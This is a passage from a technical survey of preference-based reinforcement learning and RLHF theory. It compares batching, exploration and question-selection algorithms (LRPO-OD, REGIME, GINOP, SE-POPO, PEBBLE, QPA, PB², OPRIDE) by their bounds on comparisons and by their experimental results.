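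In the pure-exploration form, the person's answers affect neither the random reward nor the policies. The agent could therefore run every round first, store the pairs, and have people judge them all at the end, as in REGIME, then compute the fitted weights for the final average. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues write the algorithm with a question in every round and don't mention this option, but their proof doesn't depend on when the answers arrive. This gives a computationally feasible version of REGIME, though it needs more answers when d is larger than κ.

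### Questions in a few batches

The low-regret form can't leave the human comparisons until the end, because it needs them to find better policies along the way. To avoid waiting for comparisons in every round, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues propose a second algorithm, LRPO-OD (Lazy Randomized Preference Optimization with Optimal Design). It keeps two matrices, V for the pairs that people have judged and W for those pairs plus the ones the agent has collected since the last update.

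1. The agent runs rounds as in RPO, but draws every random reward around the weights from the last update. It compares each new policy with one fixed policy, the solver's best for those weights.
2. When the determinant of W has grown by more than a factor 1 + C since the last update, the batch is complete. C is a constant that the designer chooses.
3. The agent picks questions from the batch one at a time, each time taking the pair that raises the determinant of V the most. It stops when this determinant reaches that of W, or when it has picked as many questions as there are pairs in the batch.
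4. People answer all the questions at the same time, and the agent refits the weights.

The rule in step 2 comes from a 2011 paper on linear bandits by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári. Efroni and colleagues used it to save arithmetic, by updating a large matrix only occasionally. Here it saves waiting. By the determinant argument from REGIME's proof, the number of batches in T rounds is at most

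(d / log(1 + C)) · log(1 + T/(λd))

if feature differences have length at most 1. For d = 8, C = 1 and λ close to 1, a million rounds need at most 135 batches.

The batches get longer as learning proceeds. With one feature and pairs that always differ by 1, the first four batches contain 2, 4, 8 and 16 pairs, so the last batch contains about half of all the pairs. A larger C gives fewer batches but a larger regret bound, which is of order √((1 + C)κd³T). Going from C = 1 to C = 3 halves the bound on the number of batches and raises the regret bound by about 40%.

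Step 3 uses greedy D-optimal design ("D" stands for determinant), which picks the pair that raises the determinant the most. That is the pair with the largest norm, so this is REGIME's rule again. But the candidates are now recorded trajectories, so the agent only has to go through a list. With 1,000 pairs and 20 features, even 1,000 picks take about 400 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

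For example, suppose the gripper's height is the only feature, V starts at 1, and C = 1. The agent collects 90 pairs whose heights differ by 0.1 and then one pair whose heights differ by 1. The determinant of W is now 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9, which ends the batch. The greedy rule picks the last pair twice, raising the determinant of V to 2 and then 3, so the agent asks two questions instead of 91. The rule allows repeats, but two different people should answer them because the analysis assumes independent answers.

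If all the pairs had differed by the same amount, the greedy rule would have needed as many questions as pairs. LRPO-OD is therefore not guaranteed to reduce the number of questions. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that, by the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues, regret of order √T requires on the order of T comparisons in the worst case.

The logarithm of the determinant is submodular, so a pair adds less to it the more pairs the agent has already chosen. When λ is above 1, a 1978 result therefore guarantees that greedy picks reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest log-determinant possible with the same number of picks. The guarantee is much weaker for the determinant itself. If the best set of pairs has a log-determinant of 10, its determinant is about 22,000, but the greedy set is only guaranteed a log-determinant of about 6.32, which is a determinant of about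 556.

(The printed proof of the bound on batches assumes that the greedy picks raise the determinant of V above that of W by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/e), which the stopping rule doesn't ensure. The bound in the theorem holds without this factor if the agent asks about every pair in the batch once whenever its picks run out too early.)

### The Cartpole experiment

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithms on Cartpole, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The answers came from a program that used the task's built-in reward, so no people took part. The solver was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a policy in small steps. Each run had 30 rounds, with 30 PPO iterations and five pairs of trajectories per round, and each trajectory lasted 150 steps. The authors ran every algorithm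 ten times with different random seeds and compared three versions:

- RPO, which asks about every pair at once
- LRPO, which collects batches and asks about every pair in them
- LRPO-OD, which collects batches and picks questions greedily

All three performed about as well as PPO with the true reward. RPO used at most 150 comparisons, or about ten minutes of answering at four seconds each. LRPO-OD reached the highest reward with significantly fewer comparisons than the other two, though the paper shows its number only in a plot. In the pure-exploration form, the final policies were again competitive and LRPO-OD needed the fewest comparisons. The policies during training were poor, as the theory predicts. The theorem for LRPO-OD covers only the low-regret form, so its pure-exploration result is unproved.

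The experiment doesn't show how much of the saving comes from the greedy choice. A comparison with a version that asked the same number of questions as LRPO-OD, but picked them at random from each batch, would have tested this. A random subset might have done well too, since the task was easy and there were only 150 questions to start from.

RPO needed fewer answers but used more environment samples. The paper compares RPO's 150 answers with the 4,915,200 reward values that PPO used when it knew the true reward. Those values came from 50 PPO iterations, while an RPO run has 30 × 30 = 900. If every iteration simulates the same number of steps, RPO used about 88 million steps, or 18 times as many. Simulating them takes little time, and 30 rounds took less than three minutes on one computer.

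### When to ask

The algorithms differ in when the person answers, and this determines how often the agent has to wait and how much it can adapt its questions. The numbers in the table are for 10,000 rounds with d = 8, C = 1 and λ close to 1.

| | Every round | In batches | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | RPO, low-regret form | LRPO-OD | REGIME, or RPO for pure exploration with stored pairs |
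| Waits for answers | 10,000 | at most 82 | 1 |
| Questions depend on | all earlier answers | answers from earlier batches | no answers |
| Solver calls | 1 per round | 1 per round and 1 per batch | REGIME: 1, after an infeasible search for each pair; RPO: 1 per round and 1 at the end |

If paid workers give the answers and these take a day to arrive, asking in every round means waiting 27 years, asking in batches means waiting at most 82 days, and asking at the end means waiting one day. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe LRPO-OD as the first method in online preference-based reinforcement learning that lets people answer in parallel. People can also answer REGIME's questions in parallel, but it doesn't aim for low regret.

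Adapting questions to earlier answers matters mainly for regret, because the worst-case d²/ε² lower bound for finding an ε-optimal policy holds even for agents that adapt every question.

Batches don't reduce the number of solver calls. At the speed of the Cartpole experiment, 10,000 rounds would take about 16 hours of computing, and each call would take much longer on a harder task. Each call must also be accurate to within 1/√T. With d = 8 features, κ = 5.09 and T = κd³/ε², 1/√T is about ε/51, so a single call needs roughly 2,600 times as many episodes as solving for one known reward to accuracy ε.

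With a reward-free exploration method, the agent would need to collect those episodes only once. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that this is efficient in theory, but that practical solvers such as PPO aren't reward-free and often need many episodes. They leave open whether fewer solver calls would be enough, and whether a reward-free solver can work in practice.

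## Why does the number of comparisons grow with the scale of the reward, and can that be avoided?

In most examples so far, total rewards lay between 0 and 1, so κ was only 5.09. But κ grows like e^(r_max), where r_max is the largest total reward. Rescaling the reward doesn't help, because the noise in the person's choices fixes the unit so that a difference of 1 always means a 73% preference for the better trajectory. If r_max is 5, the person prefers the best trajectory to the worst 99.3% of the time, and if r_max is 10, they pick the worst about once in 22,000 comparisons. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that such lopsided preferences are common with language models, for example when a question has only one correct answer.

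The table shows how this affects REGIME with d = 20 features, 1,000 states and 10 actions, which make the transition term |S|²|A|d equal to 2 × 10⁸. As before, the counts leave out 1/ε², constants and the horizon.

| r_max | κ | REGIME's comparisons, κ²d² | LPbRL's comparisons divided by REGIME's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.09 | 1.0 × 10⁴ | 19,000 |
| 5 | 150 | 9.1 × 10⁶ | 23 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 1.001 |

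At r_max = 10, a person has to judge 99.9% of the trajectory pairs that REGIME collects, so separating exploration from comparisons saves almost nothing. If the exponents of κ contain 2r_max, as Zhan and colleagues print it, the number of comparisons would reach 1.9 × 10¹¹ at r_max = 5.

### One factor of κ too many

Suppose the agent wants to estimate a reward difference of 10 to within 0.1. It does this by measuring how often the person prefers the better option, and the logistic curve is so flat there that this frequency must be accurate to within 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. That takes 2.2 million answers. It would take 12 billion if each answer were as noisy as a coin flip, but the person almost always gives the same answer, so the variance of an answer is only 4.5 × 10⁻⁵.

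The variance of an answer equals the slope σ′(x) at every difference x, so it cancels one of the two slopes in the count. Using this variance therefore gives a count proportional to κ, instead of the κ² that comes from assuming every answer is as noisy as a coin flip. At r_max = 10, the κd³ that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues obtain for RPO is 1.8 × 10⁸, a thousand times less than REGIME's κ²d². If REGIME's count also had only one factor of κ, it would fall to 8.8 × 10⁶, and separation would again reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of about 24.

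This improvement depends on people making almost no careless mistakes. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, an answer's variance at a difference of 10 rises from 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 0.05, while the slope falls slightly. Estimating the difference to within 0.1 then takes about 2.8 billion answers, and the number needed again grows like κ².

### Comparing two actions

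Zhan and colleagues also propose a variant, REGIME-action, in which the person compares two actions in the same state. The person prefers a¹ to a⁰ with probability σ(A*(s, a¹) − A*(s, a⁰)), where the advantage A*(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, minus the expected reward from acting optimally from s onwards. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for the others.

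For each step h, the algorithm works as follows.

1. The agent repeatedly picks two policies, π⁰ and π¹, whose actions differ most in expected features at step h, in the states that π⁰ reaches. The measure is the same norm as in REGIME.
2. It runs π⁰ until step h and records the state. It then draws one action from each policy, and stores the state and both actions.
3. After all exploration, people judge the stored triples.
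4. The agent fits the advantage weights by maximum likelihood and always takes the action with the highest estimated advantage.

The number of comparisons depends on κ_adv instead of κ, where κ_adv is the largest value of 1/σ′ for differences up to B_adv, the largest loss that a single action can cause. Suppose the arm earns 0.5 for each of 20 steps in which it holds a carton level, so r_max is 10. If a clumsy movement tilts the carton for at most two steps, B_adv is 1, and the count for one step is κ_adv²d² = 10⁴ instead of κ²d² = 1.9 × 10¹¹. The total is H times as large. But if a clumsy first movement can drop the carton for good, B_adv is 10 and the reduction disappears, even if this can happen in only one state, because B_adv is a maximum over all states and actions.

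The advantage also has to be linear in the features. It depends on the transitions as well as the reward, so the answers no longer depend only on the reward. If an engineer replaces the gripper, the reward weights still hold, but the advantage weights have to be learned again.

The main assumption is that people judge an action by what would happen if the arm acted optimally afterwards. Zhan and colleagues take this model from the 2023 paper by Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, and they don't test it on people. It can fail when people imagine steering the arm themselves. Suppose a delivered drink is worth 10. A fast route past the pan succeeds 95% of the time if the arm moves optimally from there on, and a slow route succeeds 90% of the time. The fast route's expected reward is 0.5 higher, so the model predicts that a person prefers it 62% of the time. But a person who imagines steering may expect the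 fast route to succeed only half the time, and would then prefer it 2% of the time. The agent learns to take the slow route, and more answers only make it more certain of that choice.

Small misjudgements can also add up. If a person's estimate of each advantage is off by at most η, the agent may lose up to 2η at every step, or 2Hη over an episode of H steps. Keeping this maximum loss to 0.1 over 20 steps requires η to be at most 0.0025. Researchers could test the assumption that people's answers follow A* in a simulator with a known reward, where they can compute A*.

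AURORA, the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, needs only the weaker assumption that experts judge actions as if they would take over afterwards, but its guarantee is also weaker. In the example, the agent would learn to take the slow route, which is the right choice only for someone who steers like the expert.

### κ in the eluder dimension

For general reward classes, κ enters the bounds through the radius of the set of consistent functions if the agent measures disagreement in rewards, as in the counting argument for the difference class. If the agent measures disagreement in probabilities, the radius contains no κ, but the eluder dimension may depend on it. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, the regret bound for generalized linear functions grows with the ratio of the curve's largest slope to its smallest, which is κ/4 for the logistic curve.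 *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) shows that the eluder dimension of these classes cannot be bounded without a lower limit on the slope.

Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, study logistic models in which the input to the logistic function lies between −S and S. They prove that a version of the eluder dimension that sums logistic losses can grow exponentially with S. For large S, their lower bound is roughly (d − 1)·e^(S/40)/(4S), which grows much more slowly than κ, which grows like e^S. The bound exceeds d − 1 only once S reaches about 290 and d is larger still. The theorem therefore shows that this dimension can't stay independent of κ, but not that it is large at ordinary reward scales.

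Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, respond with a locally sensitive eluder dimension. Let q*(z) be the true reward difference for a pair z. A pair z is independent of the earlier pairs z₁, …, zₙ if some function q in the class satisfies both

Σᵢ KL(σ(q*(zᵢ)), σ(q(zᵢ))) ≤ ε² and σ′(q*(z))·(q*(z) − q(z))² > ε².

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers that q* and q predict. The first condition means the earlier answers provide little evidence against q. The second means q is still wrong about z, with the error weighted by the slope of the curve at the true difference. The rest of the definition is the same as the ordinary one.

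With ε = 0.1, a function has to be wrong by more than 0.2 to count as a surprise about two equally good options. If the true difference is 10, it has to be wrong by almost 15. The ordinary definition counts an error of 0.1 in either case. Because the new definition requires a larger error when the true difference is larger, the new dimension is of order d for linear rewards, up to a logarithm, and does not depend on κ. The new definition also fixes one of the two functions to be the true one. The agent never has to compute the dimension, which appears only in the analysis.

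The accompanying algorithm, GINOP, is for bandits. In each round, it fits a reward function f̂ to all the answers and keeps every function that explains them nearly as well. It then plays the two options x and x′ that maximise

f̂(x) + f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′),

where ω(x, x′) is the largest disagreement among the remaining functions about the difference between x and x′. The bonus ω is zero if x and x′ are the same, which encourages the agent to compare different options.

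For linear rewards, GINOP's regret is of order d√T + κd³, up to logarithms. The first term contains no κ because the agent can't keep comparing options with very different rewards without adding a lot of regret. If two options differ by 10 in reward, at least one of them is 10 worse than the best, so the regret in that round is at least 5. As the agent learns, the rewards of both options approach the best reward, so their difference approaches 0, where the preference curve is steepest.

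The term κd³ doesn't grow with T, but it can be very large. For an average shortfall of ε, the regret bound gives about

d²/ε² + κd³/ε

comparisons. With d = 20, r_max = 10 and ε = 0.1, the first term is 40,000 and the second 1.8 billion. The second term is smaller only if ε is below 1/(κd), or about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as learning from observed rewards, which at this reward scale is true only for extremely accurate policies. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than most of the earlier methods, and about the same as a multi-phase method whose analysis also avoids the dependence on κ.

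Bakhtiari and colleagues' own remedy counts only surprises up to a limited size, and it also moves κ to a lower-order term. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that the extra regret it leaves can grow linearly with T. The objection appears to concern an earlier version of the paper, since Bakhtiari and colleagues have published a correction with a revised definition. In the correction, they thank Abeille for pointing out a serious error.

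### Choosing what to compare with

Preference-based reinforcement learning is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when it is applied to language models. In RLHF, the agent chooses a whole response to a prompt, so most of the theory treats the problem as a bandit. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that two common ways of choosing which responses to compare can fail for an exponentially long time.

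In the first example, one action is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. The agent draws both actions from its current policy, which favours actions whose reward is uncertain relative to a fixed policy. It ends up comparing the two worthless actions, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. With a probability of at least 16%, its policy stays bad for e^(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the maximum reward and β is the weight of a penalty for departing from the reference policy, the model's starting point. For r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

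In the second example, the agent always draws one of the two actions in each comparison from the reference policy, which nearly always plays an action worth 0. The two good actions are worth r_max and r_max − 2. For r_max = 10, they beat the reference action 99.995% and 99.97% of the time, respectively, so the comparisons hardly show which good action is better. With a probability of at least 1/64, the policy stays suboptimal for up to e^(r_max)/2 rounds.

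Li and Yan instead compare an action from the current policy with one from the previous policy. PR-LSVI and RPO pair policies the same way, but their bounds still contain κ. Without the penalty, Li and Yan's regret with A actions is of order (A^(3/2)·r_max^(3/2) + A²·r_max)·√T, up to logarithms, so the number of comparisons grows only like r_max³. The proof covers only bandits with finitely many actions.

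SE-POPO, the algorithm in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, works in stages. During each stage, one response in every comparison comes from a fixed policy, the sampler. The agent looks for a policy that beats the sampler as often as possible, and that policy becomes the next sampler. If the sampler is much worse than the best policy, the best policy beats it almost every time, so any policy that does nearly as well must be better than the sampler by at least a constant amount. After about r_max stages, the sampler is good enough that a difference in winning probability can be converted into a difference in reward, up to a factor proportional to r_max.

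The bound on the number of comparisons is d·r_max⁷/ε², up to logarithms and a factor for the size of the reward class. Ignoring constants, r_max⁷ is smaller than e^(2r_max) when r_max is above about 6.6, and smaller than e^(r_max) when it is above about 21. The main theorem also assumes that the probability of each answer is linear in d known features. If the reward is linear in eight features, the Bradley–Terry–Luce probabilities aren't linear in them, so d may have to be much larger than eight. The paper extends the result to a more general complexity measure, which might itself contain κ.

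An experiment with an 8-billion-parameter language model supports the idea behind the stages. A reward model judged the responses instead of a person. When both responses in each comparison came from the current policy, the trained model's win rate against the starting model rose from 87.0% after two iterations to 91.2% after three. When one response always came from the starting model, it rose only from 86.8% to 89.4%.

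*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that avoids the exponential growth by minimising preference regret, which measures how much less often the agent's policy wins against an opponent than the best policy would. If the opponent has a reward of 0, a policy with a reward of 9 wins only 0.008 percentage points less often than one with a reward of 10. So a small preference regret guarantees a high reward only if the opponent is good.

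All three algorithms choose their comparisons using earlier answers. REGIME chooses its pairs before anyone has answered, so it can't keep the two trajectories close in reward. A compromise might be to ask questions in two batches, the first to estimate the reward roughly and the second to compare only trajectories with similar estimated rewards. Bakhtiari and colleagues describe a 2022 algorithm by Faury and colleagues for logistic bandits that takes a similar approach. It starts with an approximate optimal design, which confines κ to a lower-order term.

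### Why random transitions are harder

The results without an exponential leading term cover only one-step problems, or assume that people compare actions:

| Method | Setting | Comparisons grow with the reward scale like |
|---|---|---|
| REGIME | several steps, whole trajectories | e^(2r_max) |
| RPO | several steps, whole trajectories | e^(r_max) |
| REGIME-action | several steps, single actions | e^(2B_adv) |
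| GINOP | bandits | e^(r_max), only in a term in 1/ε |
| SE-POPO | one response per prompt | r_max⁷ |
| Li and Yan's method | bandits with finitely many actions | r_max³ |

The SE-POPO paper leaves the extension to several steps open. However, an example shows that no algorithm can, in general, avoid exponential growth in the number of comparisons with the reward scale when trajectories are compared and transitions are random.

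Suppose the arm can either bring milk, which is worth 1, or try to make a full breakfast, which succeeds one time in ten and otherwise produces nothing. The agent knows these probabilities, but not whether the breakfast is worth 9 or 11. Trying to make it therefore has a value of either 0.9 or 1.1, and an agent that must be within 0.04 of the best value has to find out which. Its most informative question is whether the person prefers a finished breakfast to milk. The person picks the milk about 3.4 times in 10,000 if the breakfast is worth 9, and about 0.5 times in 10,000 if it is worth 11. By the divergence argument from the lower bounds, limiting the chance of error to 5% takes at least 7,000 answers on average if the breakfast is worth 9, and 13,000 if it is worth 11. If the breakfast is instead worth 19 or 21 and succeeds one time in 20, the agent needs at least 150 million answers on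 average.

The agent needs so many answers because it has to learn how much better the breakfast is, and a person who nearly always prefers it reveals very little about the size of the difference. In a bandit, the agent only has to find the best option, which it can do by comparing the leading candidates directly. The same is true if transitions are deterministic and known, because each trajectory is then an option that the agent can choose.

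If exploration also finds trajectories with rewards in between, the agent can measure the large difference in small steps. With three outcomes spaced evenly between milk and the breakfast worth 9 or 11, about 500 answers are enough. REGIME-action would need about 530, because the person would directly compare an attempt worth 0.9 or 1.1 with milk worth 1. But to answer correctly, the person would have to know that the arm fails nine times out of ten.

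## Do these designs save human labels in experiments?

Most experiments on learning from comparisons train neural networks on simulated robots or video games. They use hundreds of answers, or labels, far fewer than the number the theorems' formulas give. In most of these experiments, a script replaces the person. It adds up the task's true reward, which the agent never sees, and picks the clip with the higher total. This lets researchers repeat runs easily and measure exactly how well the agent did, but the script makes none of the mistakes a person would.

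### Hundreds of answers for a million steps

Christiano and colleagues did not use a separate exploration phase. With 700 human answers per task, their agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Human answers were between half as useful and fully as useful as scripted ones, except on one task, where they were more useful because people had been told to prefer an upright robot. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human answers, the agent learned a good deal on most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert. Each human result comes from a single run.

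Christiano and colleagues also tried drawing all the questions from the start of training, and the agents did poorly. On Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys. They conclude that human feedback has to be intertwined with learning. The test seems to be only weak evidence against exploring first and asking later, because its clips came from early training, when the policy was still poor and nothing had pushed it to explore. REGIME, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, explores broadly before it collects any comparisons.

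*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) added a short exploration phase. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent's only reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state it has visited, which pushes it toward unfamiliar states. It then requests human comparisons in batches throughout training. The agent learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that can reuse old experience. Whenever new answers change the learned reward, the agent recomputes the reward of every step in its memory.

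Kong and Yang put PEBBLE's budget at roughly 10² to 10³ queries and about 10⁶ environment steps. The reward-free phase is about 1% of the agent's experience, and the human answers influence how it collects the rest.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 scripted answers performed as well as SAC with the true reward. The comparison method was a version of Christiano and colleagues' algorithm that uses PPO, which can't reuse old experience. Even with up to 2,100 answers, it didn't match PPO with the true reward. The two methods differ in three ways: exploration, reuse of experience and the rule for choosing questions. Lee and colleagues separated these on the hardest task, a four-legged robot learning to walk:

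- Recomputing old rewards improved performance significantly.
- Adding the exploration phase improved both the speed of learning and the final result. It also helped the PPO method on two of the three tasks.
- Choosing questions about which the reward model was uncertain beat choosing them at random. On the two simpler tasks, it made no difference.

Kong and Yang credit PEBBLE's small number of queries to its active choice of questions, and present their theorem as theoretical validation of such results. In Lee and colleagues' own tests, however, exploration and the reuse of past experience mattered more.

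Lee and colleagues taught a one-legged simulated robot to do a backflip by answering 50 questions themselves. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for the same robot. The gap probably overstates the improvement, since neither team scored the result and in the earlier work the robot also had to land upright and flip again.

A saved label may also be worth less than the theory suggests. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further already had diminishing returns.

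### Questions about behaviour the policy never shows

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Hu and co-authors, raises the main practical objection to many ways of choosing questions. The questions have little to do with the current policy's behaviour, so the answers improve the learned reward in places the agent no longer visits. Their method, QPA, chooses questions about the policy's recent behaviour and also changes how the agent draws on its stored experience. They report substantial savings in labels and environment samples on standard simulated-robot benchmarks.

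*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with four actions. Two end the episode and have unknown rewards between −1 and 1. The other two have a known reward of 0 but lead to states where the agent can earn high rewards. A rule that selects the most uncertain rewards compares the first two actions, although the best policy takes neither.

REGIME has this weakness because it chooses all its pairs before it knows anything about the person's preferences. It still has a performance guarantee, so Yang and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that learning as much as possible about the reward isn't enough for one. REGIME's questions eventually cover every direction in feature space, including the ones that matter, but it also uses answers on the others. If there are 20 features and the first answers show that all good policies agree on 15 of them, an agent could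 concentrate on the other five. Reducing d from 20 to 5 in REGIME's formula, κ²d²/ε², would cut the number of comparisons by a factor of 16. In the worst case there is nothing to gain from adapting, because the d²/ε² lower bound also applies to agents that adapt every question.

Exploring first produces a reward-agnostic dataset that can serve many rewards, as Kong and Yang point out for agents with several tasks. As with the 50 households, this reuse saves environment samples but not human answers, so it doesn't answer the objection.

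The objection and the reply are compatible because an agent can explore once, keep the dataset for every task, and still choose its questions for each task based on the answers so far. OPRIDE works this way, but the person has to wait between questions.

### The opposite mistake

QPA can fail in the other direction, because an agent that asks only about its current behaviour may never find out that the person would prefer something else. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) show this in a simulated maze, where they compare QPA with their own method, PB². After the same four answers, both methods had learned a reward that favoured the wrong corner. After 20 answers, QPA's agent was still in that corner, while PB²'s had found the way to the goal.

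PB² trains three agents on one learned reward. The first agent only maximises that reward. The other two also get a bonus for visiting states that let a classifier tell which agent is acting, as long as their return stays above 90% of the first agent's. Questions compare clips from different agents. After each batch of answers, the other two agents copy the first agent's networks, and the bonus stops for about 5,000 steps so that they can adapt to the new reward.

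Driss and colleagues tested budgets of 4 to 20 answers in two small navigation tasks, with a script giving the answers. They compared PB² with QPA, PEBBLE, RUNE (which explores where the learned reward is uncertain) and a version of PB² that replaces the diversity bonus with a separate reward model for each agent. They also list RIME, a method for noisy answers, as a baseline but give no results for it in these tasks. Scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

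| Method | Open field, 4 answers | Open field, 10 answers | Maze, 8 answers | Maze, 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PB² | −211 | −127 | 19 | 146 |
| QPA | −406 | −112 | 31 | 111 |
| PEBBLE | −324 | −165 | 33 | 98 |
| RUNE | −360 | −147 | 36 | 90 |
| Separate reward models | −321 | −116 | 30 | 107 |

PB² did best with four answers in the open field and 20 in the maze, but it did worst with eight in the maze and was behind two other methods with ten in the open field. The results are also noisy. With 12 answers in the maze, PB² scored 85 and PEBBLE 81, with standard deviations of 45 and 63.

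The comparison may also control only for the number of labels. In the published pseudocode, all three agents act at every step. If the step budget applies to each agent, PB² collected three times as many environment samples as the single-agent methods. That could be worthwhile, since environment samples are usually easier to collect than human labels, but it makes it harder to attribute any improvement to better questions alone.

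When the script never made mistakes, PB² and QPA performed about equally well on four walking and running tasks with larger simulated robots, using 100 to 1,000 answers and 500,000 steps. When the script answered at random for clips whose returns were within 10% of each other, PB² reached a return of about 750 on a walking task with 100 answers, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. PB² compares clips from different agents, which differ more, so the script answered at random less often. Close calls probably hurt PEBBLE because by default it selects the pairs its reward model can least distinguish.

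The version with separate reward models performed much like QPA on the larger robots. This bears on the theory because PR-LSVI (Wu and Sun) and RPO (Schlaginhaufen and colleagues) also rely on randomly drawn rewards to produce varied behaviour. Their proofs set the size of the noise to match the remaining uncertainty, but Driss and colleagues found that neural networks trained on the same answers soon agree and so produce little variety.

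PB² remained competitive in some tasks when tested without the rule of asking only about recent behaviour, which QPA introduced to remedy misalignment. Misalignment may therefore matter less when several different agents supply the clips.

### Ten questions about recorded behaviour

OPRIDE comes closest to a complete separation of exploration and questions. The agent starts with a fixed set of recorded trajectories and never runs another episode. It trains two reward models on the answers so far and, for each, a value function that estimates how much reward a trajectory leads to. Then it picks the two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that maximise

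|(V₁(τ₁) − V₂(τ₁)) − (V₁(τ₂) − V₂(τ₂))|,

where V₁ and V₂ are the two value functions. The quantity is large when the two models disagree about how much better one trajectory is than the other. Because it compares values and not immediate rewards, the agent has little reason to ask about the two actions that end the episode in the example above. After the last answer, the agent learns a policy from the records. Where the two models' value estimates disagree most, it gives future rewards less weight, so that errors in the learned reward do less damage.

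Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE on robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with ten scripted answers per task and five runs. All methods used the same records and the same algorithm for learning a policy from them. On ten main tasks, OPRIDE's scores average 67 (the paper reports 65.3, which doesn't match its entries). The best baseline, which chooses questions by their expected information, averages 57, and the other three baselines average between 25 and 31. On six maze tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, OPRIDE leads the best baseline by only 57 to 53.

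Another test changes only the rule for choosing questions. Each version learns its policy with the same reduced weight on uncertain future rewards, and the averages below cover seven tasks.

| How the agent chooses its ten questions | Average of seven tasks | Inserting a peg | Sweeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 58 | 14 | 29 |
| Where reward models disagree most | 57 | 10 | 18 |
| Where value differences disagree most (OPRIDE) | 83 | 79 | 79 |

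This is the clearest evidence that well-chosen questions can reduce the number of human labels needed, but two tasks account for about two thirds of the gain over random questions. Choosing questions by disagreement about rewards, the rule most similar to REGIME's, did no better than choosing them at random.

Ten answers carry at most ten bits, enough to single out one of 1,024 candidate rewards. If they are enough for a complex task, much of the agent's performance must come from the records and the learning algorithm. Yang and colleagues also trained agents with a reward of zero for everything, which makes this possible to check. On a pushing task, the zero-reward agent scored 57.5 without labels. OPRIDE scored 59.1 with ten labels, and all four baselines scored below the zero-reward agent. On a sweeping task, ten labels raised the score from 29 to 78.5.

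The records also contain behaviour that an agent exploring without a reward would have to discover itself. In each Meta-World task, 50 of the 1,000 trajectories come from a scripted policy for that task with some noise added, and the other 950 come from a version of that policy that acts at random 80% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how much good questions can help once exploration is mostly solved.

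More answers helped on most tasks Yang and colleagues checked. Going from 10 to 30 answers raised the score from 50 to 79 on a hammering task and from 51 to 83 on the pushing task (where a separate set of runs had given 59), and 100 answers added little more. The agent retrains its models after each answer, so the person has to wait between questions. Ten answers at four seconds each take 40 seconds, while training a reward and a policy takes about an hour per task on one graphics card.

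Yang and colleagues also recruited 15 people with gaming experience, who each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games. OPRIDE had the best score in all five, for example 257 against 154 for the next best method on Breakout. Yang and colleagues write that OPRIDE chose the questions, but they don't make clear whether the baselines also used answers to questions they had selected themselves, so the test may not measure the effect of how the questions are chosen.

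### A bound that separates the two costs

The theorem behind OPRIDE covers a different algorithm. This version keeps every reward function consistent with the answers and computes a cautious policy for each from the records. It then runs the two policies about which the rewards disagree most, and asks about the resulting trajectories. With N recorded trajectories and K questions, the average policy falls short of the best by at most the order of

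√(C·log(N|Q||Π|) / (N(1−γ)²)) + √(κ·dim·log(KM) / (K(1−γ))).

C measures how poorly the records cover the best policy's behaviour, and |Q| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The difference class has M members, and dim is its eluder dimension.

The first term shrinks with more recorded data, and the second with more comparisons. To get the second below ε, the agent needs about κ·dim/((1−γ)ε²) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, however complicated the transitions are. This is the same separation that REGIME achieves, for general reward classes.

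The printed proof seems to be missing a factor of κ. Converting errors in predicted probabilities into errors in reward can multiply the squared errors by κ², as in the counting argument for the difference class, but the proof multiplies them by only κ. The bound is uninformative for the experiments with or without the extra factor. With ten questions and γ = 0.99, K(1−γ) is only 0.1, and if each step can earn up to 1, total rewards can reach 100, where κ exceeds 10⁴³.

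The experiments also take their questions from the records, not from new episodes. For this case, Yang and colleagues add a third term, of order √(C′·log(NM)/(N(1−γ))), where C′ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often the records do. More answers can't reduce this term.

### Choosing questions without an environment

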